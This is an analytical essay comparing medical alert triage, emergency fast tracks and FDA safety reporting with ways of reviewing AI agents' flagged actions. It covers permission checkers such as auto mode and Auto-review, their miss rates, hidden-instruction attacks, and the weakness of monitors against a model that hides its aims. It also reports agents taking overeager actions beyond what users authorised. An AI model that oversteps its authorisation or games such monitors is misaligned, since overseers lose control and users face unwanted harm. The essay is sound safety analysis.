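Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, came closer to testing workload separately. Its software already hid alerts for mild drug interactions but showed those for intermediate and severe ones. On 22 January 2014, the hospital also switched off the intermediate alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

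The remaining alerts looked the same as before. Warnings about interactions, allergies and duplicate drugs all appeared in one window, in identical type, when the clinician tried to sign the orders. Clinicians had to click for details to learn how severe an interaction was. The hospital had used severity to decide which alerts to show, but had not made the severe ones more prominent or harder to dismiss.

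The workload fell, with the share of drug orders that set off at least one alert dropping from 25.6% to 16.0%, or from about 62,000 orders to about 39,000. Among orders with alerts, the share that clinicians withdrew rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

A single window could contain several alerts, so the researchers often could not tell which one the clinician had acted on. They therefore looked separately at orders that had set off only one alert.

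| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% (1,429 of 18,544) | 7.7% (1,799 of 23,290) |
| Allergy | 21.4% (486 of 2,274) | 17.9% (394 of 2,199) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe alerts, while the later one covers only severe alerts. The rate could have risen even if clinicians responded to severe alerts just as before.

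To see how, assume that the earlier period also had 4,461 severe alerts, about 23% of the total, and that clinicians accepted 175 of them, the same 3.9% as later. That leaves 223 acceptances among the other 14,756 alerts, a rate of about 1.5%. The two groups then combine to give the rate that the hospital recorded before the change:

0.23 × 3.9% + 0.77 × 1.5% ≈ 2.1%

Removing the group with the lower rate raises the average. A rate of 1.5% for intermediate alerts is plausible, since clinicians have more reason to override a less serious warning. The researchers conceded that comparing severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

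The other two rows are a better test of whether clinicians became more attentive, because the hospital didn't change the rules for those alerts. If fewer interruptions had restored their attention, they should have accepted more warnings about duplicates and allergies. Acceptance of duplicate alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell.

Even this test has a flaw, because the change added orders to the single-alert figures. An order that set off both an allergy alert and an intermediate interaction alert would have been excluded before the change but counted afterward. That helps explain why the number of single duplicate alerts rose by almost 5,000. The extra orders may have differed from the rest, so the small fall in acceptance of allergy alerts doesn't show that the change did harm. But there is no sign of the general recovery in attention that the hospital wanted.

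This result counts against the slide's explanation for the gap between Paterno's two hospitals. Bayview removed more than a third of its alert-generating orders from clinicians' screens and gained little beyond what arithmetic explains. Perhaps it needed to remove more, since about one order in six still set off an alert. Most of the remaining single alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and clinicians overrode more than nine in ten of those. The alerts' design may also have mattered more than their number. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* suggests that the hospital would probably also have to change how alerts looked and behaved, and cites several studies in which doctors accepted more of the critical alerts when those were more intrusive than the rest.

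The timing of warnings matters for agents too. Bayview's clinicians saw the warning only when they tried to sign, after choosing the drug and completing the order. A warning when they first entered the drug would have reached them before they completed the order. Similarly, someone who learns of a dangerous command before an agent starts a long task can easily redirect it, whereas learning of it at the final step means throwing away the work.

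### When a third of the alerts are severe

A top tier is useful only if reviewers have reason to take it seriously. Recent hospital studies suggest that alerts labeled severe can be so common, and so often irrelevant to the patient, that routinely overriding them is reasonable.

*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined the medication alerts for 160 patients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The hospital had already switched off 12 of its alert software's 19 kinds of check and allowed only four to interrupt doctors. The software still produced 1,799 alerts for these patients and rated 609 of them, or 34%, as severe.

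Pairs of pharmacists then checked all the severe alerts, along with 38 alerts about duplicate prescriptions. They judged 535 of these 647 alerts medically correct. Only 105, about one in six of the total, were both correct and important for the particular patient, given the patient's test results and other medicines. For example, the blood-pressure drug candesartan and the diuretic spironolactone can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the warning makes little difference to a patient whose potassium is normal.

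The same problem arises when a monitor grades an agent's command without knowing where it will run. Deleting a database is usually severe, but it is trivial if the database is a test copy the agent made ten minutes ago. The share of correct alerts that mattered to patients ranged from 9% to 41% across Erlangen's four departments, so doctors in one department had much more reason to trust the software than doctors in another.

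Sorting also helps less when the top tier is crowded. If 34% of the hypothetical company's 1,000 daily flags were severe, they would take up 340 of the 400 reviews its team can manage. An urgent flag could still wait most of the day behind others with the same label. The company would need to rank flags within the tier or set a stricter rule for entering it.

In intensive care, a "severe" label can become routine. *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions*, a study of 1,170 admissions to one hospital's intensive care unit, found that 66% set off at least one severe alert and 30% set off three or more. Many of the alerts concerned sedatives given with painkillers, whose combined effect on the nervous system is predictable.

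In an exploratory check of 50 episodes, the researchers found documented clinical consequences in 32 and documented action by staff in 29. These results are much more favourable than Erlangen's, although the two studies asked different questions. A recorded consequence doesn't prove that the interaction caused harm, and the researchers recommend treating the alerts as signals to interpret in context. An alert can therefore point to a real effect that an intensive-care doctor already knows about.

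At Erlangen, pharmacists did much of that interpretation. They discussed 150 of the patients with doctors on ward rounds and recorded 244 interventions, such as recommending a change of drug. The doctors accepted 225 of these (92%). That rate is far higher than for automated alerts in the American hospitals, but the pharmacists chose which cases to raise and could answer questions in person. They also found 158 of the 244 problems without help from the alerts. The result supports having someone check a flag's context before it interrupts a decision-maker, though that check takes staff time that a label does not.

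Some hospitals have focused on reducing the number of alerts. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that Valley Children's Healthcare halved its alerts and nearly tripled their informational value. Staff had been closing pop-ups almost by reflex, because many appeared at the wrong moment, went to the wrong person or repeated what the reader already knew. A severity label would not have fixed any of those faults. More informative alerts are more worth reading, but the improvement doesn't establish that staff prevented more harm.

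Drug safety specialists still value tiers. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which draws on a panel of experts, describes tiering by severity as one of the most important measures for reducing overrides. It also found no consensus on the number or names of the levels. The US Veterans Administration uses two, "critical" and "significant", while another proposal has five. Organisations that run agents will also have to choose how many tiers to use, and they can assign actions to the wrong tier whatever number they choose.

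### A label without consequences

The hospital studies don't test the main advantage of a sorted queue. A drug alert appears on the screen of the doctor who placed the order, so nobody has to choose which alerts to open. The studies therefore cover only the part of the catch rate that depends on what people do after they see a warning. Sorting mostly affects whether anyone opens the flag in time. If the severity scores are reasonably good, it follows arithmetically that reviewers who start with the highest scores will open more of the serious flags in time.

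The invented company's unsorted queue has a catch rate of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 29%. If the company adds coloured labels but reviewers keep taking flags in the old order, the labels can only improve recognition. Raising recognition from 80% to 90% would be a substantial improvement for a label, but it would lift the catch rate only to 32%. Sorting the queue by the same severity score would raise the catch rate to 65%, even with recognition still at 80%.

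A hard stop doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising the danger. Suppose the company automatically blocks the 20 most severe flagged actions each day before they run, and these include half of the dangerous actions that the monitor flags. Reviewers open the next 400 flags, which include another 40% of the dangerous ones. The company then stops or catches 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 74% of dangerous actions.

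| Use of the severity score | Dangerous actions stopped or caught | Harmless actions refused each day |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, with better recognition | 32% | 0 |
| Labels decide the order | 65% | 0 |
| Labels decide the order, with a hard stop for the top 20 | 74% | 19 |

These numbers are invented, and the hard stop looks good partly because its tier is small. If the company refused all 400 of its most severe flagged actions each day, it would stop 81% of dangerous actions but also refuse 398 harmless ones. Staff would probably find ways around such a rule or demand its removal.

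The approval tier that AWS recommends is less strict than a hard stop, because a reviewer who misjudges an action can still approve it, as many doctors did when they overrode severe drug warnings at the hospital without tiers. The tier mainly protects against delays in review, since the action doesn't go ahead if nobody responds. An organisation could reserve hard stops for the few actions that no reviewer should be able to approve alone.

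One member of the drug-safety panel suggested a way to choose those actions. The panellist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when a doctor could easily prescribe something else, because there is less reason to accept the risk. The same reasoning applies to agents. Refusing to let an agent delete old branches does little harm if it can archive them, and an agent that is refused often finds a safer route, as Codex did after four of the seven denials in OpenAI's example. Refusal does more harm when an agent is restoring a failed hospital database and the only available fix looks dangerous. That action needs a reviewer who can answer within minutes, and a high place in the queue helps only if one is on duty.

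## The case for separate channels

A separate channel is one way to make sure that a reviewer is on duty for catastrophic actions. The company writes a rule for which flags qualify, such as those for any action that deletes live data or sends files outside the company, and gives them to people who handle nothing else.

### What reserved reviewers add

Suppose the invented company reserves two of its ten reviewers for the 80 most severe flags each day, and the other eight open the next 320. On an ordinary day, the whole team would have opened the same 400 flags in a single queue sorted by severity, so separation alone doesn't increase the number of dangerous actions that reviewers see.

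Separate channels protect severe flags better than a sorted queue when the team is under pressure. A sorted queue works only while everyone follows the order. Reviewers who leave 600 flags unopened every day, and whose manager counts the flags they close, have a reason to clear five easy ones before starting a hard one. That temptation grows if a new version of the monitor doubles the number of minor flags. The two reviewers reserved for severe flags don't face it, because they never see the extra flags.

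Reviewers in separate channels can also specialise. Someone who handles only possible data leaks learns which outside addresses belong to the company's suppliers and whom to phone about the others. Specialists also look for only one kind of target, and searching for two at once tends to make people less accurate. Suppose the top 80 flags include 70% of the dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and the next 320 include another 20%. If specialists review the top 80 and recognise 90% of the dangers there, while their colleagues still recognise 80% of those in the next 320, the catch rate is 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8), or 71%, compared with 65% for the sorted queue. The whole gain comes from the assumed improvement in recognition, which the company would have to confirm with seeded tests.

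Reviewers reserved for the most serious flags can have a deadline and powers that would be impractical for the whole team. OpenAI has roughly this kind of rule for critical flags, giving its response teams 30 minutes to clear the flag or pause the activity. A company might let a handful of trained people stop an agent over a short list of dangers, but few companies would give every reviewer that authority for every flag.

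The main weakness of a small team is that a surge in the flags it handles can overwhelm it. If a fault in the monitor gave 300 harmless actions top severity scores in one day, the ten reviewers sharing a sorted queue could still open all 380 of the most severe flags. Two reserved reviewers would open 80 of them, or 21%, unless they could call on their colleagues. On quiet days, they may have too little to do.

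### A fast track in a small hospital

Many emergency departments run a fast track, a separate area where staff treat patients with simple, less urgent problems and send them home quickly. Separate review channels for AI agents would likewise stop minor and severe cases from competing for places in the same queue, although the proposal moves out the severe cases rather than the minor ones.

Strathroy Middlesex General Hospital, a 54-bed hospital in Ontario, opened a daytime fast track in June 2010. The hospital usually had only one emergency doctor on duty and hired no extra doctors or nurses for the fast track. It set aside one nurse and five of its 15 assessment areas, and the doctor moved between the fast track and the rest of the department. *A Daytime Fast Track Improves Throughput in a Single Physician Coverage Emergency Department* (Copeland and Gray, 2015) compared 3,575 visits from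 2009 with 3,729 from 2011. Canadian hospitals grade urgency from 1, the most urgent, to 5, and national guidelines set a maximum wait for each level.

| Urgency level and maximum wait | Median wait, 2009 | Median wait, 2011 | Within the maximum, 2009 | Within the maximum, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (15 minutes) | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 15% | 18% |
| Level 3 (30 minutes) | 86 minutes | 87 minutes | 12% | 12% |
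| Level 4 (60 minutes) | 98 minutes | 85 minutes | 28% | 34% |
| Level 5 (120 minutes) | 65 minutes | 59 minutes | 72% | 83% |

The changes were statistically significant only for level 4 patients, who accounted for about half of all visits. These patients also left the hospital 22 minutes sooner. Copeland and Gray concluded that a fast track can speed up care for minor cases without harming sicker patients.

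The sicker patients did not benefit either. Half of those at level 2 still waited 40 minutes or more for a doctor who should have seen them within 15. If minor cases had been taking up beds that urgent patients needed, moving the minor cases elsewhere should have shortened that wait. Copeland and Gray assumed that the doctor was the bottleneck in a department like this, and the hospital still had only one doctor.

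The fast track also changed which patients waited longer. In 2009 the median patient at level 3 saw a doctor 12 minutes sooner than the median patient at level 4, but by 2011 the median level 3 patient waited two minutes longer. The doctor was supposed to see the most urgent patients first, then go to the fast track and treat several patients in a row. Those patients were generally less sick than the ones still waiting on the acute side, and had often arrived later.

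The fast track may not account for all of the improvement, because trainee doctors worked about three more hours a day in 2011 than in 2009 and the hospital had added one assessment room. The researchers also did not measure whether patients' health improved or worsened. Patients at level 3 stayed 11 minutes longer in 2011, which could be due to chance but could also reflect a small harm.

### How a fast lane can reverse the order

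The same reversal can happen when each lane has its own reviewer, even if both reviewers take their flags in the right order, because nobody compares the two lanes. Suppose one person reviews severe flags, which take 20 minutes each, and another reviews minor flags, which take one minute each. At 10:00, a flag about a possible data leak arrives with two severe flags ahead of it, and a flag about a wrongly named file arrives with five minor flags ahead of it. The second reviewer opens the flag about the file at 10:05, and the first opens the one about the leak at 10:40.

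If the two reviewers had shared one queue sorted by severity, each would have taken one of the earlier severe flags at 10:00, and one of them would have opened the possible leak at 10:20. In this example, separation doubles the wait for the most important flag because severe flags take longer to review. Severe cases will often take longer among agents' actions, as they do among patients.

Researchers at Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York found that such reversals were common there. They looked at pairs of patients who had arrived at almost the same time, one more urgent than the other. In about 40% of the pairs, a clinician saw the less urgent patient first. The researchers counted the top two of five urgency levels as more urgent and the other three as less urgent, so some of the patients who went first had moderately serious problems.

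A follow-up of 126 pairs from 2023 found that 22% of the more urgent patients who went second returned to the emergency department within 30 days, compared with 10% of those who went first. That is about 11 and eight patients respectively, and the hospital admitted about five from each group. With numbers this small, chance could explain the gap, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in outcomes. Staff also hadn't chosen the order at random. The study is good evidence that a fast lane can reverse the intended order, but only weak evidence that the reversal harmed anyone.

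### Quick lanes and careful work

Reviewers in a quick lane may also be less thorough. In *Emergency Care Efficiency vs. Quality*, Hao, Sun and Xu studied two years of records from two hospitals in Alberta, Canada. Each doctor worked in only one area during a shift, so the separation was more complete than at Strathroy. Each fast track had two of the 15 daily shifts and handled about a fifth of its hospital's emergency patients.

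In the fast tracks, 3.9% of patients came back within 48 hours of going home, compared with 6.6% in the main area. This difference doesn't by itself show that the fast tracks are safer, because nurses send healthier patients to them.

Hao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the nurses' response to crowding. When the main area was unusually busy compared with the whole department, nurses sent more patients to the fast track. Two patients with similar problems could therefore go to different areas because one arrived at a busier moment, so a difference in their outcomes is more likely to reflect the area than their health. Crowding can also harm patients directly, so the researchers adjusted for how full each area was during treatment and how many patients the doctor had.

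In this comparison, treatment in the fast track increased the 48-hour revisit rate by 8.2% for patients with the most complex problems and by 2.3% for those with problems of medium complexity. Doctors in the fast track ordered fewer laboratory tests and CT scans and prescribed fewer drugs at every level of complexity. Having fewer tests and drugs probably did little harm to patients with simple problems, who are easier to diagnose.

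A return visit is an imperfect sign of poor care, because some people get worse even with good treatment. The estimates also apply only to patients whose placement depended on how busy the hospital was. These are the borderline cases, though, and a review team is most likely to choose the wrong channel for borderline cases.

When the specialists are busy, it is tempting to send uncertain flags to the quick lane. Reviewers there expect trivial cases and may spend less time on each. Suppose they recognise only 50% of the dangerous actions they open, down from 80%. The invented company's catch rate is then 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 66%, and it loses nearly all the benefit of having specialists.

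Urgency was also a poor guide to who belonged in the fast track. In the main dataset, more than half of fast-track patients were at urgency level 2 or 3, and some of them had simple problems that a doctor could treat quickly. In a simulation based on the two hospitals' records, Hao and colleagues got promising results from choosing patients by complexity and from rules that weighed crowding against the risk to the patient.

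For agents too, severe cases can be simple to review and minor ones complex. An attempt to delete a live customer database is severe, but a reviewer who knows the system may see within a minute that nobody asked for it. A change to who can read a log file looks minor, but the reviewer may need an hour to find out what the logs contain. A quick lane is reasonable for flags that are both minor and simple, but if it takes every flag with a low severity score, its reviewers will also get some they can't judge quickly.

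### Urgent reports from drug trials

American drug regulation has an unusually well-documented separate channel, with a written rule for what enters it and an audit of what came through. A company testing a new drug on people must quickly report certain harms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the doctors running its trials.

eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the current text of the regulation, sets three conditions for this expedited reporting. The harm must be serious, such as a death or a hospital stay. It must be unexpected, meaning that the document describing the drug's known risks doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. And there must be evidence suggesting that the drug caused it.

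The company has 15 days to report an event after deciding that it qualifies. For an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, it has seven days from first receiving the information. Because this shorter deadline starts earlier, the company can't gain time by taking longer to assess the event. A deadline for reviewing severe flags could likewise start when the monitor raises the flag, rather than when someone confirms that it is serious.

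The FDA adopted the present version of the rule in 2010 because it thought the urgent channel was receiving too many reports. In *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), the agency explained that companies may have been over-reporting serious events when they had little reason to blame the drug. These reports could complicate or delay the detection of a real danger. In a cancer drug trial, for example, some patients will die of cancer, and one such death gives the FDA almost no information about the drug.

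Before its final rule, the FDA proposed that companies report an event if they couldn't rule out a link to the drug, according to *NEW Draft Guidance*, a presentation by Gouge, an official at the agency. Companies can rarely rule out a link in a single patient, so that test would have required them to report almost every event. The final rule requires positive evidence of a link. A company writing an entry rule for severe flags faces a similar choice of wording, because "might cause serious harm" describes nearly any command an agent runs on a live system.

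The new rule didn't have the effect the FDA wanted. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), by FDA staff, describes an audit of 160 randomly chosen reports sent to the agency's cancer and blood-disease office in 2015. Only 22 (14%) were informative. The office had received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014. If 14% of those were informative, about 2,400 useful reports a year arrived among more than 15,000 others. The number of reports per drug under study rose slightly after the rule changed.

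More than half of the 160 audited reports described side effects already listed among the drug's known risks (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). Only 38 met all three conditions, and 16 of those concerned events that doctors would expect in such patients anyway, leaving 22 informative reports.

The audit covers one office, whose patients are often very ill, and its sample of 160 leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points. Even so, it is strong evidence that a clear entry rule doesn't keep useless reports out of a channel if the people applying it have reasons to ignore it. The auditors blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of legal liability, and uncertainty about when to report a pattern of events. A company may be sued for failing to report a real danger, whereas a useless report mostly takes up other people's time.

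A monitoring team could easily end up with the same incentives. If managers blame it for every missed danger but never for a useless flag, it will keep widening its definition of "severe". A share of 14% would still be high for agent review, since only about 1.4 of the 80 daily flags in the invented company's severe channel concern dangerous actions. That channel can work with a far higher share of false alarms than the FDA's, provided its reviewers have time to open every flag.

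### Reviewing the rest in aggregate

Under drug regulation, companies must still review events that are too common to interpret one at a time, but they review them as a group. Gouge gives strokes and heart attacks among elderly patients as examples. Some will happen whether or not the drug is dangerous, so the useful evidence is how often they happen.

Under one approach Gouge describes, the company predicts the number of such events before the trial begins. It then counts them across all patients without checking who received the drug, because that knowledge could bias the trial. If the total is well above the prediction, a group kept apart from the staff running the trial learns which patients took the drug and compares the rates.

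Suppose a company expects 20 heart attacks in a year among 1,000 elderly patients, half of whom take the drug, but counts 35. The separate group finds that 26 were in patients taking the drug and nine were in the others. No single heart attack would have revealed the problem, but the comparison strongly supports an urgent report.

FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), which announced the final guidance in December, describes changes meant to reduce how often companies need to reveal who received the drug. The guidance also added advice for small trials and rare diseases, where there may be too few events to compare. It isn't binding, so companies can use other methods that satisfy the regulation.

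The FDA regulation sets separate deadlines for urgent and slower reviews, but it also connects them. Companies must report a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction within 15 days, even if the reaction was already known. In each urgent report, they must also identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them. A team reviewing AI agents could likewise send a sudden rise in one kind of minor violation to the people who handle severe flags, and have those people check the agent's earlier violations before they decide.

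### Legal deadlines for serious AI incidents

Some AI laws now set separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents to authorities. These laws don't dictate how a company organises its own review queue, but the company needs some way to find serious incidents in time to report them.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The more urgent report has a shorter deadline and a different recipient, so it can go straight to people with the power to intervene.

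The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk AI systems 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Many now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive some of the incident reports. The office is solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

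These deadlines depend on someone noticing the incident. California's deadline period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a flag that nobody has opened may not start it. Anthropic did not find its January case of unauthorised access until August, and a deadline counted from discovery would not have shortened that seven-month delay.

### When separation protects severe cases

The reserved reviewers need time that nobody else can claim. A company with only one reviewer on duty is in Strathroy's position. Dividing the flags into two lists gives that reviewer no extra time, and sorting a single queue would do the same job more simply.

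A larger team needs a rule for when the severe channel falls behind. For example, once a severe flag has waited ten minutes, the next free reviewer from any channel could take it. In the earlier example, the reviewer of minor flags would take over the second severe flag by 10:10. The specialist could then open the possible data leak at 10:20, as early as in the sorted queue. This works only if the other reviewers have enough training to judge severe flags, so they need some of the specialists' knowledge.

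The entry rule should describe the action and the system it affects, and shouldn't become stricter because the specialists are busy. The company also has to check both channels for misplaced flags. An audit as large as the FDA's would take one of the invented company's reviewers about four days, and would show how many flags in the severe channel belonged there. A random sample from the other channel would show which dangerous actions the rule had missed. Reviewers in that channel should be able to move a flag to the severe channel immediately, without proving that the action is dangerous.

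Finally, the people who open severe flags must be able to stop the agent themselves. If a specialist opens a flag within a minute but then spends an hour looking for a manager who can pause the agent, the separate channel has not protected the data.

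## The case for leaving minor violations to automated review

Minor flags left out of a channel for severe cases still need review, and software can do it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built products on a version of this idea. On this view, people should see only what automated review can't settle, because each routine question takes attention that a serious one may need.

### Too many questions

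Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command or change a file, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Users may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them and each one matters more. But plans may also give users more to disagree with, while most commands are safe to approve, so the gap is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

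Many users avoid the approval questions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff. An organisation that asks for approval too often can therefore end up with less review than one that asks rarely.

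### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets low-risk actions go ahead, puts the rest through the fast filter and slower check described earlier, and asks the user only after repeated blocks. If no user is present, it ends the session. It also suspends the broadest approvals users have written in advance because, according to Anthropic, these would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. The slower check compares an action with more than twenty rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The rules cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work.

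Both checks read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the checks to approve an action. It also found that the checks were less accurate when they were given both the explanations and the results of earlier actions. But without this information, the checks sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job, for example, it may have looked up the job's number or invented it.

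After a mistaken block, the agent usually needs just one more attempt, whereas a mistaken flag in a human queue takes a reviewer several minutes. Software can therefore flag many more actions than a review team can. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode by default.

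A review team that automated only its minor flags would rely on software less than auto mode does, because in auto mode software also makes the first decision about severe actions. In one case inside Anthropic, the software stopped commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the software should never approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

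### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode on 25 March 2026. They come from three sets of actions: ordinary actions by its employees' agents, real actions that were dangerous, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
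| Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the filter blocked, so it can reduce false alarms by overturning blocks but can't catch anything the filter missed. Each time it wrongly overturns the block on a dangerous action, it adds another miss.

The 52 real dangerous actions were "overeager" ones, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted. The full system missed about nine of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and software may be worse at catching those.

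Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the software had correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the software's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. For its most severe flags, a review team can more simply ask the user whether they meant to authorize the action.

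Anthropic's newer figures look better but measure different things. In August it reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in an experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, had also tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the system. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't describe real use, so the 17% from March remains its only published miss rate for real overeager actions.

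Results from outside the company are less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel an old computing job, but similar jobs belonged to other people. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

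Auto mode is designed not to check edits inside the project folder, which accounted for 51 of its 115 misses. It also allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that it did check, and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they built every request around an unclear boundary. Their results still suggest that the weakness Anthropic found, in judging what a user has agreed to, can be severe when the request is vague.

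A broader test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a modest benefit. Across 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. But the agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4%. These results don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it, because the researchers used other companies' models as both the agent and the checker. They also ran the two conditions in different software, which may explain part of the difference.

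### Codex and its reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review gives a second agent the sole job of deciding whether an action should run. The agent doing the work has an incentive to treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing it. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, but Auto-review denied only seven.

The low number of denials doesn't show how many dangerous requests were among the 713 that Auto-review approved. To estimate that, OpenAI measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies. It used mostly artificial examples because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

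| Type of test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Actions prompted by hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 99.3% |
| A hard set of longer sequences of actions | 96.1% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. For instance, in the longer sequences the reviewer succeeds if it would reject any one action. Recall on hidden instructions also falls from 99.3% to 90.2% when OpenAI includes other kinds of attack, such as deleting or tampering with data. OpenAI says the reviewer judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. If that is right, the reviewer already treats minor harm more leniently, as an organisation would want it to.

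In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products against hidden instructions in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and about 6% of the time with Auto-review. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but there was little room for auto mode to improve on the models' own resistance, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

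OpenAI states that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, and a scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless. High recall on an agent's honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence that Auto-review would catch an agent trying to avoid detection. OpenAI's testers also found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands. The company recommends using other kinds of monitoring alongside it, such as reading the model's written reasoning.

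### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from ordinary use is a set of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 that it had a model re-grade. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (at least 7 on Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

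Part of the gap could arise because the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each group do serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are then 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode has not reduced serious harm. Flagging could plausibly differ in this way because an auto mode session might be flagged for an action the software had already blocked. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives each one more chances to cause harm and could make auto mode look worse than it is.

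Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. Anthropic advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual group would contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may differ from other users. Anthropic gives percentages but not the number of sessions, so readers can't judge how much of the gap might be due to chance.

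Randomly assigning users to the two modes would answer most of these questions. Anthropic could also learn something by comparing harm across all sessions before and after August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many users.

Even a fair comparison would not settle how to organise a review team, because it would compare software with users interrupted in the middle of their own work. A trained reviewer who opens flags all day might do better or worse than those users. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

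### Meta stops looking for minor violations

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went further in January 2025. It stopped using its filters to scan for every breach of its rules and focused them on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It acted on less severe violations only after someone reported them. It also raised the level of confidence required for its filters to remove content. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, called this a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer posts by mistake.

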